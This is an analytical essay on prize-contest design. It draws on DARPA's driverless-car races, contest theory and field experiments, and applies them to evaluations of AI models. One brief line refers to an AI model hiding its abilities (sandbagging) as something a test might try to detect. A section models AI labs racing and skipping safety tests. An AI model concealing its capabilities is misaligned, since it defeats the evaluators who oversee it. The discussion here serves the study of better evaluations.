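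These are mostly organisers' accounts of what entrants wanted, so they deserve some caution, but the spending figures are consistent with them. In Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize*, Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, estimates that the project cost about $500,000. The prize was $2 million, but Negron told Schroeder that he had put the chance of any team winning in 2005 at 10 to 20%. At those odds, the prize was worth $200,000 to $400,000 on average even to a team that was certain to beat all its rivals, which is less than Stanford spent. Stanford may have been more optimistic than Negron, but the $500,000 also probably leaves out a good deal of donated work, since staff from Volkswagen and Intel helped to build Stanley.

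Stanford was an exception to the general pattern Kay describes, in which a prize covers only part of the winner's costs. The X Prize winner spent about $30 million to win $10 million, and one lunar lander team spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million. Other teams in DARPA's races could spend much less than Stanford, and Strat said it was possible to enter for under $20,000.

Strat estimated that DARPA got the equivalent of $10 million to $20 million of research from the field as a whole in the 2004 race. DARPA paid no prize that year, but running the event cost close to $12 million, so it got roughly $0.80 to $1.70 of research for each dollar it spent. Schroeder adds that the estimate may not allow for teams duplicating one another's work. Prizes are often praised for drawing in many times their value in private money, but by this measure the 2004 race fell far short of that.

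### What would have happened without the prize

DARPA's best argument for the races is a comparison with its own earlier methods. It had funded driverless ground vehicles through ordinary contracts for years, and the managers told Schroeder that progress had been slow and that the same companies kept coming to its briefings. The races brought in new people, including a stereo manufacturer who changed how driverless cars sense their surroundings. They also gave everyone a fixed deadline for getting a complete vehicle to work. It is hard to imagine Volkswagen, Intel and a large group of Stanford students getting a car ready for the desert by October 2005 without a race that month.

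The comparison has weaknesses, though. The people who judged the contracts too slow were also running the replacement. Schroeder also reports that DARPA saw faster progress in pilotless aircraft than in ground vehicles, so driving across rough ground may have been harder than flying, and the contracts less to blame. The earlier research may also have made the problem solvable by 2005, in which case the race got the credit for arriving at the right time. Ordinary research also continued during the race, and Kay notes that the prize programme was only a small share of DARPA's research and development in this area.

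Better hardware does not explain much of the jump from 7 miles to 132, because hardware does not improve enough in 19 months. Stanley also had computing power to spare, with two of its six computers idle during the race. Over 10 or 20 years, though, better hardware was surely important, since Stanley relied on satellite positioning, laser scanners and several fast computers.

The failure in 2004 probably explains more of the progress. The first race's route gave Stanford its target speed and a place to test, and the performance of the leading vehicles encouraged the team's focus on software. These benefits came from holding a race and did not depend on anyone winning a prize. Negron said DARPA's managers had thought from the beginning that they would need to run the contest at least twice.

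Most of the 2005 applicants had not applied in 2004, so the difference between the two races partly reflects who took part, as well as how much each team improved. Attracting stronger teams is an achievement for a contest, but it can move talent from one project to another without adding much to overall progress. If Stanford's researchers would otherwise have worked on some other robot, the race's net contribution is smaller by whatever they would have learned from that work.

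Neither case study is enough to establish how large the effect was, because neither includes a comparable technology developed without a prize. A reasonable guess is that DARPA's races brought practical self-driving forward by a few years, mainly by drawing in new people, setting a deadline and testing whole vehicles. The cash probably mattered less than the event, though it helped to get attention. It therefore seems safe to say that the race caused some of the progress, but not that a single $2 million prize caused most of it.

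### The 2007 Urban Challenge

DARPA changed the incentives for its next race. The Urban Challenge, held on November 3, 2007, put driverless vehicles in a mock city in California, where they had to obey traffic laws and deal with other moving cars. DARPA (2006) announced prizes for the first three places and offered selected teams up to $1 million each in advance for development. In return, the government would get limited rights to use the technology. Teams without this funding could still enter, and would receive $50,000 for taking part in the qualifying event and another $100,000 if they got through it.

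The prizes then changed at least twice. A 2006 copy of a Wikipedia article reports that DARPA withdrew the cash prizes that October, apparently because the law had changed. By the time of the race, DARPA had restored them and doubled the second and third prizes from the amounts first announced.

| | 2005 race | 2007 race, as first announced | 2007 race, final terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First prize | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
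| Second prize | None | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Third prize | None | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Development money in advance | None | Up to $1 million per selected team | Up to $1 million each for 11 teams |

According to Kay, the final terms for the third race set a total budget of $24 million, half of it for funding teams in advance. Schroeder at one point mistakenly attributes the advance funding to the second race.

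In 2007, 11 of the 89 applicants reached the final (not necessarily the 11 with advance funding), and six completed the course. Carnegie Mellon's team won, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech's Victor Tango. DARPA had admitted almost the same share of applicants to the 2005 final, about 12%, but only 22% of those finalists completed the route, compared with 55% in 2007.

The new incentives don't explain all of this improvement, because the teams also had two more years of experience, the best ones had Hall's sensor, and the course was completely different. Still, the 2007 race is evidence against the view that paying only the winner was essential. DARPA had just seen a winner-take-all race succeed, yet for a harder task it chose to divide the money among several teams and pay some of it early. Kay reports that the advance funding helped some of the best performers stay in the contest, especially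 the smaller teams.

The months without cash prizes could have been a useful test of how much the prizes mattered, but the advance funding makes the result hard to interpret. A team that kept working that winter might have done so because DARPA was already paying for its car.

### From finishing a course to dependable use

Stanley's 418 miles without a serious failure were impressive for 2005, but they are weak evidence of dependability. If failures happen at random and at a constant rate, a car that fails every 140 miles on average has about a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. The same car would fail on a 132-mile course more often than not. Showing that a vehicle can safely drive millions of miles takes far more testing than any race can provide.

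During the winning run, Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, for up to about a second, which put nonexistent obstacles on its map. Four of the stalls made it swerve significantly. In one case Stanley drove briefly onto the bank beside the road, and in another it swerved on an open lake bed with nothing in the way. These errors only delayed Stanley in an empty desert, but they could have been fatal with a car in the next lane. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

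In 2000, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The wording referred to "remotely controlled technology", so vehicles did not have to drive themselves to count. The armed forces still missed the goal by a very wide margin. In March 2014, DARPA's examples of military work that followed from its races were still development projects.

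Civilian use took a long time too. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, fifteen years after Stanley's win. By 2026, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but only within areas the operators had chosen.

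## What economic theory says about winner-take-all prizes

To work out how much a prize should make people spend, economists typically treat the contest as a game. Each entrant chooses how much to spend with its rivals' spending in mind, and pays for its own effort whether it wins or loses. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys these models, which grew out of work on lobbying. Lobbying effort is mostly wasted, but the sponsor of a race like DARPA's offers the prize because it wants the entrants' effort.

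### What $2 million should buy

In the simplest model, a team's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A team that accounts for a tenth of the money has a one-in-ten chance. Suppose that *n* identical teams compete for a prize worth *V*, that one team spends *g*, and that all the teams together spend *S*. The team's expected profit is *Vg*/*S* − *g*, and its best level of spending follows in three steps:

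1. One more dollar raises the team's chance of winning by (*S* − *g*)/*S*².
2. The team should keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize money, which happens when *V*(*S* − *g*)/*S*² = 1.
3. Identical teams all spend the same, so *S* = *ng*. Putting this into the equation gives *g* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

For the 2005 race, *V* was $2 million and *n* was 23. If the cash had been the only reward, each team should have spent about $83,000 on engineering, for a total of $1.91 million, leaving each an expected profit of about $3,800. If more teams enter, each one spends less, but the total rises toward the value of the prize without reaching it.

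Actual spending was much higher, at least among the top teams. Stanford spent about $500,000, six times the model's figure. For the 2004 race, DARPA estimated that the whole field produced $10 million to $20 million of research, although the prize, and therefore the model's limit on total spending, was $1 million. With a 10 to 20% chance of a winner, as Colonel Negron estimated, the model's figure for 2005 drops to between $8,000 and $17,000 per team.

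The most likely explanation is Kay and Schroeder's, that the cash was only one reason to enter. The formula gives a rough estimate of the total value of winning. If all 23 teams had spent as much as Stanford, winning must have been worth about $12 million to each of them. If the other 22 had spent only $83,000 each, a value of about $3 million to Stanford would explain its budget. Overconfidence could also account for some of the difference, and many team members probably enjoyed the work, which the model counts as a cost.

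The model also poorly predicts who enters. Corchón shows that when teams differ in ability, the weaker ones may do best to spend nothing. In a field of 22 equal teams, a 23rd would stay out if its costs were 5% higher than theirs. Yet the real field ranged from Team DAD's two men to Stanford's group of about 50. Small teams had even less reason than Stanford to enter for the money alone.

Teams spend less to win a prize when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In a more general version of the model, a team's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power between 0 and 1. At 0, the contest is a lottery and nobody spends anything. At 0.5, a large field spends about half the value of the prize in total. A sponsor who wants effort should therefore try to make the test measure effort accurately.

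### One prize or several

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) analyzes how a sponsor should divide a fixed sum into prizes to get the most total effort. In its model, the contestant who puts in the most effort always wins first prize. Contestants are risk-neutral, and each knows its own ability but not its rivals'. A single prize is always best if each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last one, or less. If each extra unit costs more than the last, several prizes may be better.

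Moving money from the first prize to a second one makes the most able contestants try less hard, since they gain less from winning. Weaker contestants, who had little hope of the first prize, try harder. If each extra unit of effort is as hard to add as the last, the loss of effort always outweighs the gain. If each extra unit is harder to add than the last, a smaller first prize reduces the most able contestants' effort less, because they are already working at a level where more effort is hard to add. Weaker contestants can still add effort easily.

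In Moldovanu and Sela's example with three contestants, costs rise with the square of effort, and the least able contestant's costs are up to twice the most able one's. The split that produces the most total effort is roughly 63% for first place and 37% for second, or $1.26 million and $740,000 out of $2 million. By their formulas, total effort is only about 4% higher than with a single prize, and a contestant of the highest possible ability works about 25% less. A sponsor who mainly wanted one outstanding entry would do better with one prize. A single prize may have suited DARPA in 2005, when one finisher was enough to show that the course could be completed.

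The best number of prizes depends on the entrants, so a sponsor would have to know a good deal about them before using theory to decide how many to offer. Olszewski and Siegel (2017), in *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, study contests with many entrants and find that a long series of gradually smaller prizes is typically best when the entrants dislike risk. Two men paying for a car out of their savings presumably dislike risk more than a large company does. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, instead study contestants who choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. They find that winner-take-all then produces the most effort for a wide variety of effort costs, including rising ones.

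All of these results assume that more effort is better, which makes sense if the aim is to speed up a technology. A test meant to inform the public mainly needs developers to take part and its scores to be accurate. So even if a single prize produces the most effort, that is a weak argument for using one in a shared evaluation.

### When hiding results and sharing the prize works better

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) compares ways of dividing a prize and announcing results when nobody knows whether the goal is achievable. In a public winner-take-all contest, the sponsor announces every success immediately and pays only the first contestant to succeed. In a hidden equal-sharing contest, the sponsor announces nothing until the deadline, then divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. Contestants in a hidden contest know what the task is but not how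 their rivals are doing.

Their simplest example has two teams and two periods. To illustrate it, suppose each period is a year, the prize is $2 million, and there is a 50% chance that the goal is feasible. If it is, a team that works for a year has a 50% chance of reaching it. A year's work costs $180,000. Both teams work for the first year, and at least one fails. The table shows what a second year of work is then worth to a team that failed. For the public contests, the values are for a team that has also seen its rival fail.

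| | Results public | Results hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all | $150,000 | $125,000 |
| Successful teams share equally | $150,000 | $208,000 |

A second year is worth its cost only in the hidden equal-sharing contest. In the public winner-take-all contest, if both teams fail in the first year, the chance that the goal is feasible falls from 50% to 20%. A team that succeeded in the second year would win $1.5 million on average, because its rival might succeed in the same year and take half. The second year is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $1.5 million, or $150,000, which is less than it costs, so both teams give up.

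In the hidden equal-sharing contest, a team that fails knows only about its own failure, so it puts the chance that the goal is feasible at 33%. Its average winnings from success are lower, at $1.25 million, but the second year is still worth about $208,000. Each team therefore continues unless it has already succeeded, and the chance that at least one reaches the goal rises from 37.5% to 47%.

Neither hiding the results nor sharing the prize works alone. If the sponsor hides the results but still pays only the first success, a team has to worry that its rival has already won. If the sponsor shares the prize but announces the results, two teams that have seen each other fail are just as discouraged as before. Each may also be tempted to wait and see how the other does.

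In the general version, Halac and colleagues assume that the teams are equally able and don't mind risk, and that the sponsor gains nothing from a second success. They also consider only rules that never pay a later success more than an earlier one. Hidden equal sharing is the best of these rules if a team that knew the goal was feasible would work for an equal share of a prize split among all the contestants. Public winner-take-all is best if such a team wouldn't work even for half the prize. In between these cases, the sponsor should not reveal any successes until a certain number of teams have succeeded. If everyone is sure from the start that the goal is feasible, the sponsor has no reason to hide successes.

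DARPA's races fit this model poorly, because in the model a rival's failure is purely bad news. Every team failed in public in 2004, yet 160 new teams applied for the next race (DARPA had also doubled the prize), and the failures seem to have taught people what to fix. The argument for secrecy is probably stronger for a goal like reliably detecting whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, where repeated failures might convince people that it can't be done. A sealed test could easily meet the secrecy condition, since its organiser can withhold all the results until the end.

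### How luck rewards gambling

Paying only the winner can also change what entrants submit. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasting competitions in which the organiser compares predictions with what happened. Events are partly a matter of chance, so a weak forecaster can easily win by luck. This gives good forecasters a reason to distort their predictions.

Suppose ten forecasters all predict values close to zero for a quantity that could turn out far above or below it. If all ten are honest, each has a one-in-ten chance of being closest. But a forecaster who reports a number slightly above everyone else's will win almost every time the result is high, which is nearly half the time, even though the distorted forecast is less accurate on average.

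The same thing can happen in a test of AI models. Suppose that a developer expects to score 4 points below its only rival, and that luck moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). Its chance of winning is about 8%. If it switches to a method that scores a point lower on average but has a standard deviation of 6 points, its chance rises to about 21%. A developer that cared only about its average score would not make the switch. In the 2005 race, too, a team that came second earned no more from DARPA than one that crashed in the first mile, so a team that was slightly behind had a reason to drive faster than was sensible.

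Kim and colleagues' result about risk does not remove this problem, because even if a winner-take-all prize makes contestants work harder, the winner may still be the one whose gamble paid off. This is especially bad for a safety test, where a sponsor should not encourage entries that usually behave well but occasionally fail badly.

Less noise helps with both problems. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, under some symmetry conditions, if the organiser can score them against the true probabilities rather than the outcomes. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so they suggest using the average prediction of the most accurate competitors instead. In data from a contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and in a second, smaller dataset, the new scores predicted how well people did on other questions better than the standard scores did. Because the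 forecasts had already been made, these tests couldn't show whether the new scoring would also have made people more honest.

A contest among three or four AI developers would not have a large crowd to average over, but its organiser could use more questions. Suppose two models would get 50% and 52% of all possible questions right. If each answers 500 and luck affects their scores independently, the weaker model scores higher about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 questions, this falls to about a tenth.

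### How a copier can take the whole prize

Open contests in which anyone can build on the current best solution have a different weakness. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) gives an example with a $1,000 prize. Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and then Alice raises it to 14. The organiser publishes every improvement, so a third person can copy Alice's code, raise the score by 0.01 and collect the full $1,000, while Alice gets nothing.

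Some obvious fixes create new problems. If the organiser pays $600 for first place and $400 for second, Alice can submit her two steps under different names and take both prizes, so Carol loses her $400. If the organiser adds a bonus of $50 for each accepted step, Alice can split one step into two and earn another $50. Zanolini and Le applied the rules of a real $20,000 challenge to the record of one of its tracks and found that, in one prize period, the leading solver could have earned $9,600 instead of $6,000 by using two names. Zanolini and Le don't suggest that anyone did this.

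Their alternative is to pay for each improvement at a price fixed in advance. At $100 a point, Alice earns $1,000, Carol earns $400 and the copier earns $1. Entering under extra names or splitting an improvement into smaller steps doesn't change the total earned. The organiser has to cap the total payout, because otherwise there is no limit to what the prize could cost.

This works well if the scores are exact, but noise causes problems here too. When Zanolini and Le compared training runs of a small model, 8 times out of 20 their check accepted a change that only renamed a variable. Someone could resubmit a useless change until it was accepted by chance. Zanolini and Le propose a fee for each submission, high enough to cancel the expected profit from luck. Even so, the organiser's budget ended below zero in 35 to 42% of their simulated challenges.

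DARPA's race was safe from this kind of copying, because every team had to bring a finished vehicle to the start. A sealed test would give developers the same protection within a single round, since they would commit to their models before anyone published anything. Rivals could still learn from the published methods before the next round.

If DARPA had offered more than one prize in 2005, multiple entries from the same institution would have been a problem. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third. Under the final prize terms of the 2007 race, they would have earned a total of $1.5 million, compared with Stanford's $2 million for winning. A test with several prizes should probably limit each developer to one prize, however many models it enters.

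### When the prize is market leadership

Finishing the desert race sooner put nobody outside it at risk. Some models of AI development are much gloomier, because in them the prize is leadership of a huge market and moving fast is itself dangerous. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful.

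Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100. By skipping its safety tests, a lab can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but it also creates a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. If neither lab skips the tests, each can expect 50. If only one skips them, it can expect 54 (60% of 90) and its rival 36. If both skip them, each can expect only 40.5. Each lab therefore does better by skipping the tests whether or not its rival does, even though both would do better if neither skipped them.

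Gan applies this kind of reasoning to speed. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Arriving early helps a lab win the market but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead over two tied rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

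A lab has to decide whether one more month of delay is worth it. Gan measures the benefit by how much the month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. With *N* labs, a racing lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly arrival dates affect who wins, and *π* is the prize's share of the labs' total value. The first part is *Nr* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner. The second part comes from winning the prize at a rival's expense, which is a gain for one lab but not for the labs as a group.

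With three labs and Gan's illustrative values, the two parts come to 0.75% and 7.5% a month, or about 8.3% in total. A rule that set the same pace for every lab would need a reduction of only *r*, or 0.25%. So the racing labs turn down many delays that would benefit them all.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
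| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs act separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Restraint by one lab achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan also expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but sets no limit on pace, to have little effect on speed.

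### Why complete sharing would end the race

Openness can stop the race in Gan's model without any rule on pace. If every lab immediately publishes every finding about capability, they all work from the same knowledge, so no lab can get ahead and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* disappears from the calculation. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward, so its effect on the shared danger is proportional to its effect on the arrival date. This reduces *Nr* to *r*, and the labs slow down to the pace a common rule would set.

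Real disclosure would fall well short of immediate, complete sharing. DARPA's technical papers did, and a test that disclosed only scores would fall even shorter. A delay before publication gives a lab a head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without publishing their own.

A shared evaluation might help in a more modest way. Gan describes a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which a slower pace is harder to sustain when the companies' capabilities are hidden. Regular public scores would help each developer see whether the others were keeping to an agreement. But a developer would also see how far behind it was, which might make it speed up.

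### How far the racing results depend on their assumptions

Gan's numbers illustrate a mechanism and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Gan then chose *κ* so that the labs would race at that speed. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that they would. What it adds is the comparison with other arrangements, and several assumptions affect this:

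- **The danger.** If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.
- **The role of the prize.** At the higher level of danger, competition for the prize explains 65% of that gap on average, and at the lower level 44%. The rest comes from labs ignoring the danger they create for one another.
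- **The length of the period.** If it lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84. If it lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes the labs choose the assumed pace.
- **Safety research.** Gan assumes that knowledge about safety keeps building up over time. If it didn't, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

The model also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety and leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way. It is hard to imagine any company agreeing to spend only 0.06% of its computing power on better models. The version with at most a year's delay seems more realistic, but its benefits are much smaller.

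The direction of the argument is more convincing than the numbers. A developer that expects to gain customers by being first has a reason to hurry, and it would bear only part of the harm if something went wrong. When Gan halves the prize's share of the labs' value and keeps *κ* fixed, capability research drops from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Making first place more valuable has the opposite effect. DARPA wanted its teams to hurry, but a sponsor worried about AI risk should be careful about offering a prize for the most capable model.

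### A $2 million prize against commercial stakes

The cash itself would hardly matter to a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, the company takes in the 2005 prize of $2 million about every 16 minutes. The law behind DARPA's races authorised up to $10 million in cash prizes, which Anthropic takes in in less than 80 minutes.

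In the simple contest model, three equal developers competing for $2 million would each spend about $444,000. To make each of them spend $170 million, or 1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, the sponsor would have to offer $765 million.

Revenue is not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. But a developer might also care about how winning affects its sales. If first place in a well-known test raised Anthropic's revenue by 0.1% for one quarter, the increase would be $17 million, more than eight times the 2005 prize. Winning would then be worth far more than the prize money, and the sponsor would have little control over how much it was worth.

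The sponsor could still influence how developers share that value through what it publishes. A ranking gives most of the attention to the winner, much like a winner-take-all prize. A list of the models that met a fixed standard gives every developer on it the same credit, which is closer to equal sharing. This choice would probably affect frontier developers more than any division of $2 million. The money could do more for people with less at stake, such as university researchers who write the questions or look for flaws in the test.

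## Experiments and field data on prizes, rankings and disclosure

In economic theory, the best design for a contest depends on assumptions about the entrants, such as whether they dislike risk. Researchers have tested some of the theory's predictions on programmers and students, mostly in online contests. In the best of these studies, they assigned the contest rules at random.

### One prize or ten

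Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, directly tested winner-take-all prizes. With the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large biotechnology company, they ran a weekend software contest for students and employees of local technology firms. The 184 people who signed up had 54 hours to develop software that would give small clinics and laboratories in Mexico access to high-quality medical equipment. Ninety-three worked alone, and the rest formed 39 teams.

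Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned entrants to one of two prize schemes, each worth $15,000. One scheme gave all the money to the best entry, while the other split it among the best ten, with $6,000 for first place and $600 each for fifth to tenth. Entrants competed only against others under the same scheme. Six industry experts scored the entries on novelty and four other criteria, and Graff Zivin and Lyons converted the scores into ranks, with higher numbers for better entries.

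| | One prize | Ten prizes | Chance of a gap this large if the scheme made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who submitted an entry | 33% | 30% | 71% |
| Average overall rank | 2.74 | 2.43 | 23% |
| Average novelty rank | 3.21 | 2.61 | 4% |

Entries under the single prize were clearly more novel but did no better on the other four criteria. When a study measures several outcomes, one of them can easily show a difference by chance, and the experts had only 42 entries to judge. But novelty was the only criterion for which Graff Zivin and Lyons had a clear prediction beforehand, so the result deserves some weight.

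The paper also concludes that the single prize led teams to produce more. Teams were 23 percentage points more likely to submit an entry, but the standard error was about 16 points, so the difference could well be due to chance.

People signed up before they knew which scheme they would face. That makes the comparison fairer, but it means the experiment can't show whether a single prize discourages people from entering. A survey taken before the results came out suggests it might. People under both schemes, including the eventual winner of the whole $15,000, said they preferred several prizes. This matters a lot for a voluntary AI test, which has to persuade developers to take part before its prizes can influence them.

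### The number of rivals

The programming competition platform TopCoder runs regular algorithm contests in which everyone gets the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. It divides entrants into "rooms" of up to 20 people who compete directly with one another. Some people sign up but don't appear, so room sizes vary, mostly for reasons unrelated to the problems. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used this variation to study the effect of extra rivals. Their data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, counting each room's attempt at a problem as one contest.

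Each additional rival lowered the average score by an estimated 4.6 points, after adjusting for the skill of the people in each room. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would therefore lower the average by about 23 points, or 8%. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points per additional rival, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Two effects explain the difference. Each person in a bigger room has less chance of winning and seems to try less hard. But more people also attempt the problem, which makes it more likely that someone does unusually well. Suppose equally skilled people's scores follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 15 scores will be about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.87. If five extra rivals lower everyone's score by 23 points and the standard deviation is 100 points, the best score falls by about 10 points. If the standard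 deviation is 300 points, the best score rises by about 16.

Extra rivals should help more when nobody knows which approach will work. To test this, Boudreau and colleagues compared problems that drew on one area of knowledge with problems that combined several. In a typical single-area problem, competitors had to work out how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. In a problem that combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, they had to work out the chance of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

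| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems from one area | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The increase of 2.2 points may be due to chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of problem is fairly clear. Driving across the desert in 2005 was much more like the basketball problem, since it combined several fields and nobody had done it before. So DARPA was probably right to want many teams, even if some would have worked harder against fewer competitors.

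These results are about reaching the best solution, and a large field doesn't necessarily help identify the best competitor. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the top-rated person in a room was 7% less likely to win for each extra area a problem drew on, although this estimate was not statistically significant. If it is right, a single contest is least reliable for identifying the best competitor on the problems that benefit most from many entrants.

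Strong competitors may also react differently from everyone else to having more rivals. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, examines 2,775 people in 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment. Most did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, the least skilled hardly reacted, and below the top the harm grew with ability.

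*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers a theoretical explanation for this. It corrects an earlier model in which every contestant tries less hard as the field grows. In the corrected model, the best of the entrants is likely to be better when there are more of them, so a very strong contestant may have to work harder to stay ahead. The companies in an AI test would presumably be more like the strongest programmers, so extra entrants might well not discourage them. But almost all the rooms in the 2011 study had between 15 and 20 people, so the study offers little evidence of what happens when a fourth developer joins three others.

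### Sharing solutions during a contest or after it

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) studied when contestants should reveal their work. The 733 participants, also from TopCoder, had two weeks to write a program for Harvard Medical School that identified the gene segments making up a genetic sequence. An automatic test ran each program on 100,000 sequences and scored its speed and accuracy.

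Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided participants into three groups of about 245 with similar skills. In the first, nobody saw anyone else's program until the end. In the second, everyone could read and reuse the full code of every submission as soon as it came in. The third group worked in secret for a week and then shared everything. All three could see one another's scores throughout.

| | Shared at the end | Shared from the second week | Shared throughout |
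| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing throughout led to less work. Fewer people took part, and those who answered a survey reported about 10 hours of work on average, compared with 14 in the group that shared at the end. Yet the group that shared throughout produced a much better program. Of the 33 people in it who submitted something, 30 had looked at other people's code, opening an average of 34 submissions each. They could start from the best program so far, while people in the group that shared at the end spent a lot of effort on approaches someone else had already tried.

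When rivals can copy a discovery immediately, a contestant has less to gain from working on it, but everyone else benefits more. Sharing also narrows the search. The group that shared throughout used fewer approaches and concentrated on the more promising ones, which worked well on this problem. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that on another problem a group could settle too early on an approach that never becomes very good.

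The experiment had hundreds of participants but only one contest under each rule. One exceptional programmer in the sharing group could explain much of the gap between 71 and 100, especially since the others could copy that person's code. The third group came out between the other two on most measures, which is reassuring but adds only one more contest. Boudreau and Lakhani say that the trade-off generalises, but that the better performance under sharing should not be treated as a general result.

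The payment rules also differed, though each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the first group, the top five split all of it. In the group that shared throughout, the top five got half, and the other half went to people whose earlier programs the winners said they had used. Some of the drop in effort may therefore come from the smaller prizes for finishing in the top five.

The 2005 race most resembled the group that shared at the end, except that DARPA didn't require teams to publish their code. But the 2004 and 2005 races together look a little more like the third group, because teams could read about their rivals' earlier vehicles before trying again.

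If the experiment is a good guide, DARPA gave up some speed for more variety, which may have been a good trade. David Hall's spinning laser scanner was very different from what most teams used, and he might not have built it if he could have copied Stanford's sensors in the spring of 2005.

Participants in a contest can share their work immediately and still try hard if they don't depend on winning. Boudreau and Lakhani cite the Human Genome Project, in which more than a thousand scientists agreed to release their data within 24 hours in return for stable, guaranteed funding. AI developers earn their money by selling models that are better than their rivals', so they would give up much more by sharing immediately.

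Immediate sharing is also a more basic problem for a test meant to compare developers, because once everyone can copy the leading entry, the scores no longer measure what each developer could do alone. The 90th-percentile score was 94 in the group that shared throughout and 47 in the group that shared at the end, and presumably much of that difference came from reuse. Disclosing entries only after scoring avoids this problem.

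### Live rankings

Kaggle hosts contests in which people try to predict something from data, such as which insurance policy a customer will buy. It scores each submission on data whose answers the contestants can't see. Scores on one part of these data determine a public ranking that changes as submissions come in, and scores on another part decide the winner. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) asked whether the live ranking makes people try harder. In theory, it could discourage them, because someone who sees a rival far ahead may give up. It could also make them try harder, because someone who would have stopped at a score that seemed good enough may see that it isn't and keep working.

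Lemus and Marshall studied 57 large Kaggle contests, which had an average of 894 teams and about $30,000 in prizes. Every contest had a live ranking, so they could not compare these contests directly with ones that had no ranking. They instead built a model of how teams decide whether to make another submission or quit, fitted it to the record of each contest, and used it to simulate the same contest without a ranking.

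In the simulations, the ranking increased the number of submissions by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from the stronger teams. The ranking increased submissions most where they were costly relative to the prize, and where the scores of strong teams varied a lot. But in about a fifth of the contests, the best score was higher without the ranking.

The model could be wrong about how people behave, so Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 220 students at the University of Illinois, whom they split into 44 contests of five. For ten days the students tried to predict the missing values of a mathematical function, and the best predictions in each contest won a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a live ranking.

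Contests with a ranking received about 39 submissions each, compared with about 8 for those without. The best score was also higher with a ranking, by 30% of the average best score. This is strong evidence that feedback mattered to these students. Because there were 44 separate contests, one unusual person could distort the result much less than in the experiment on sharing.

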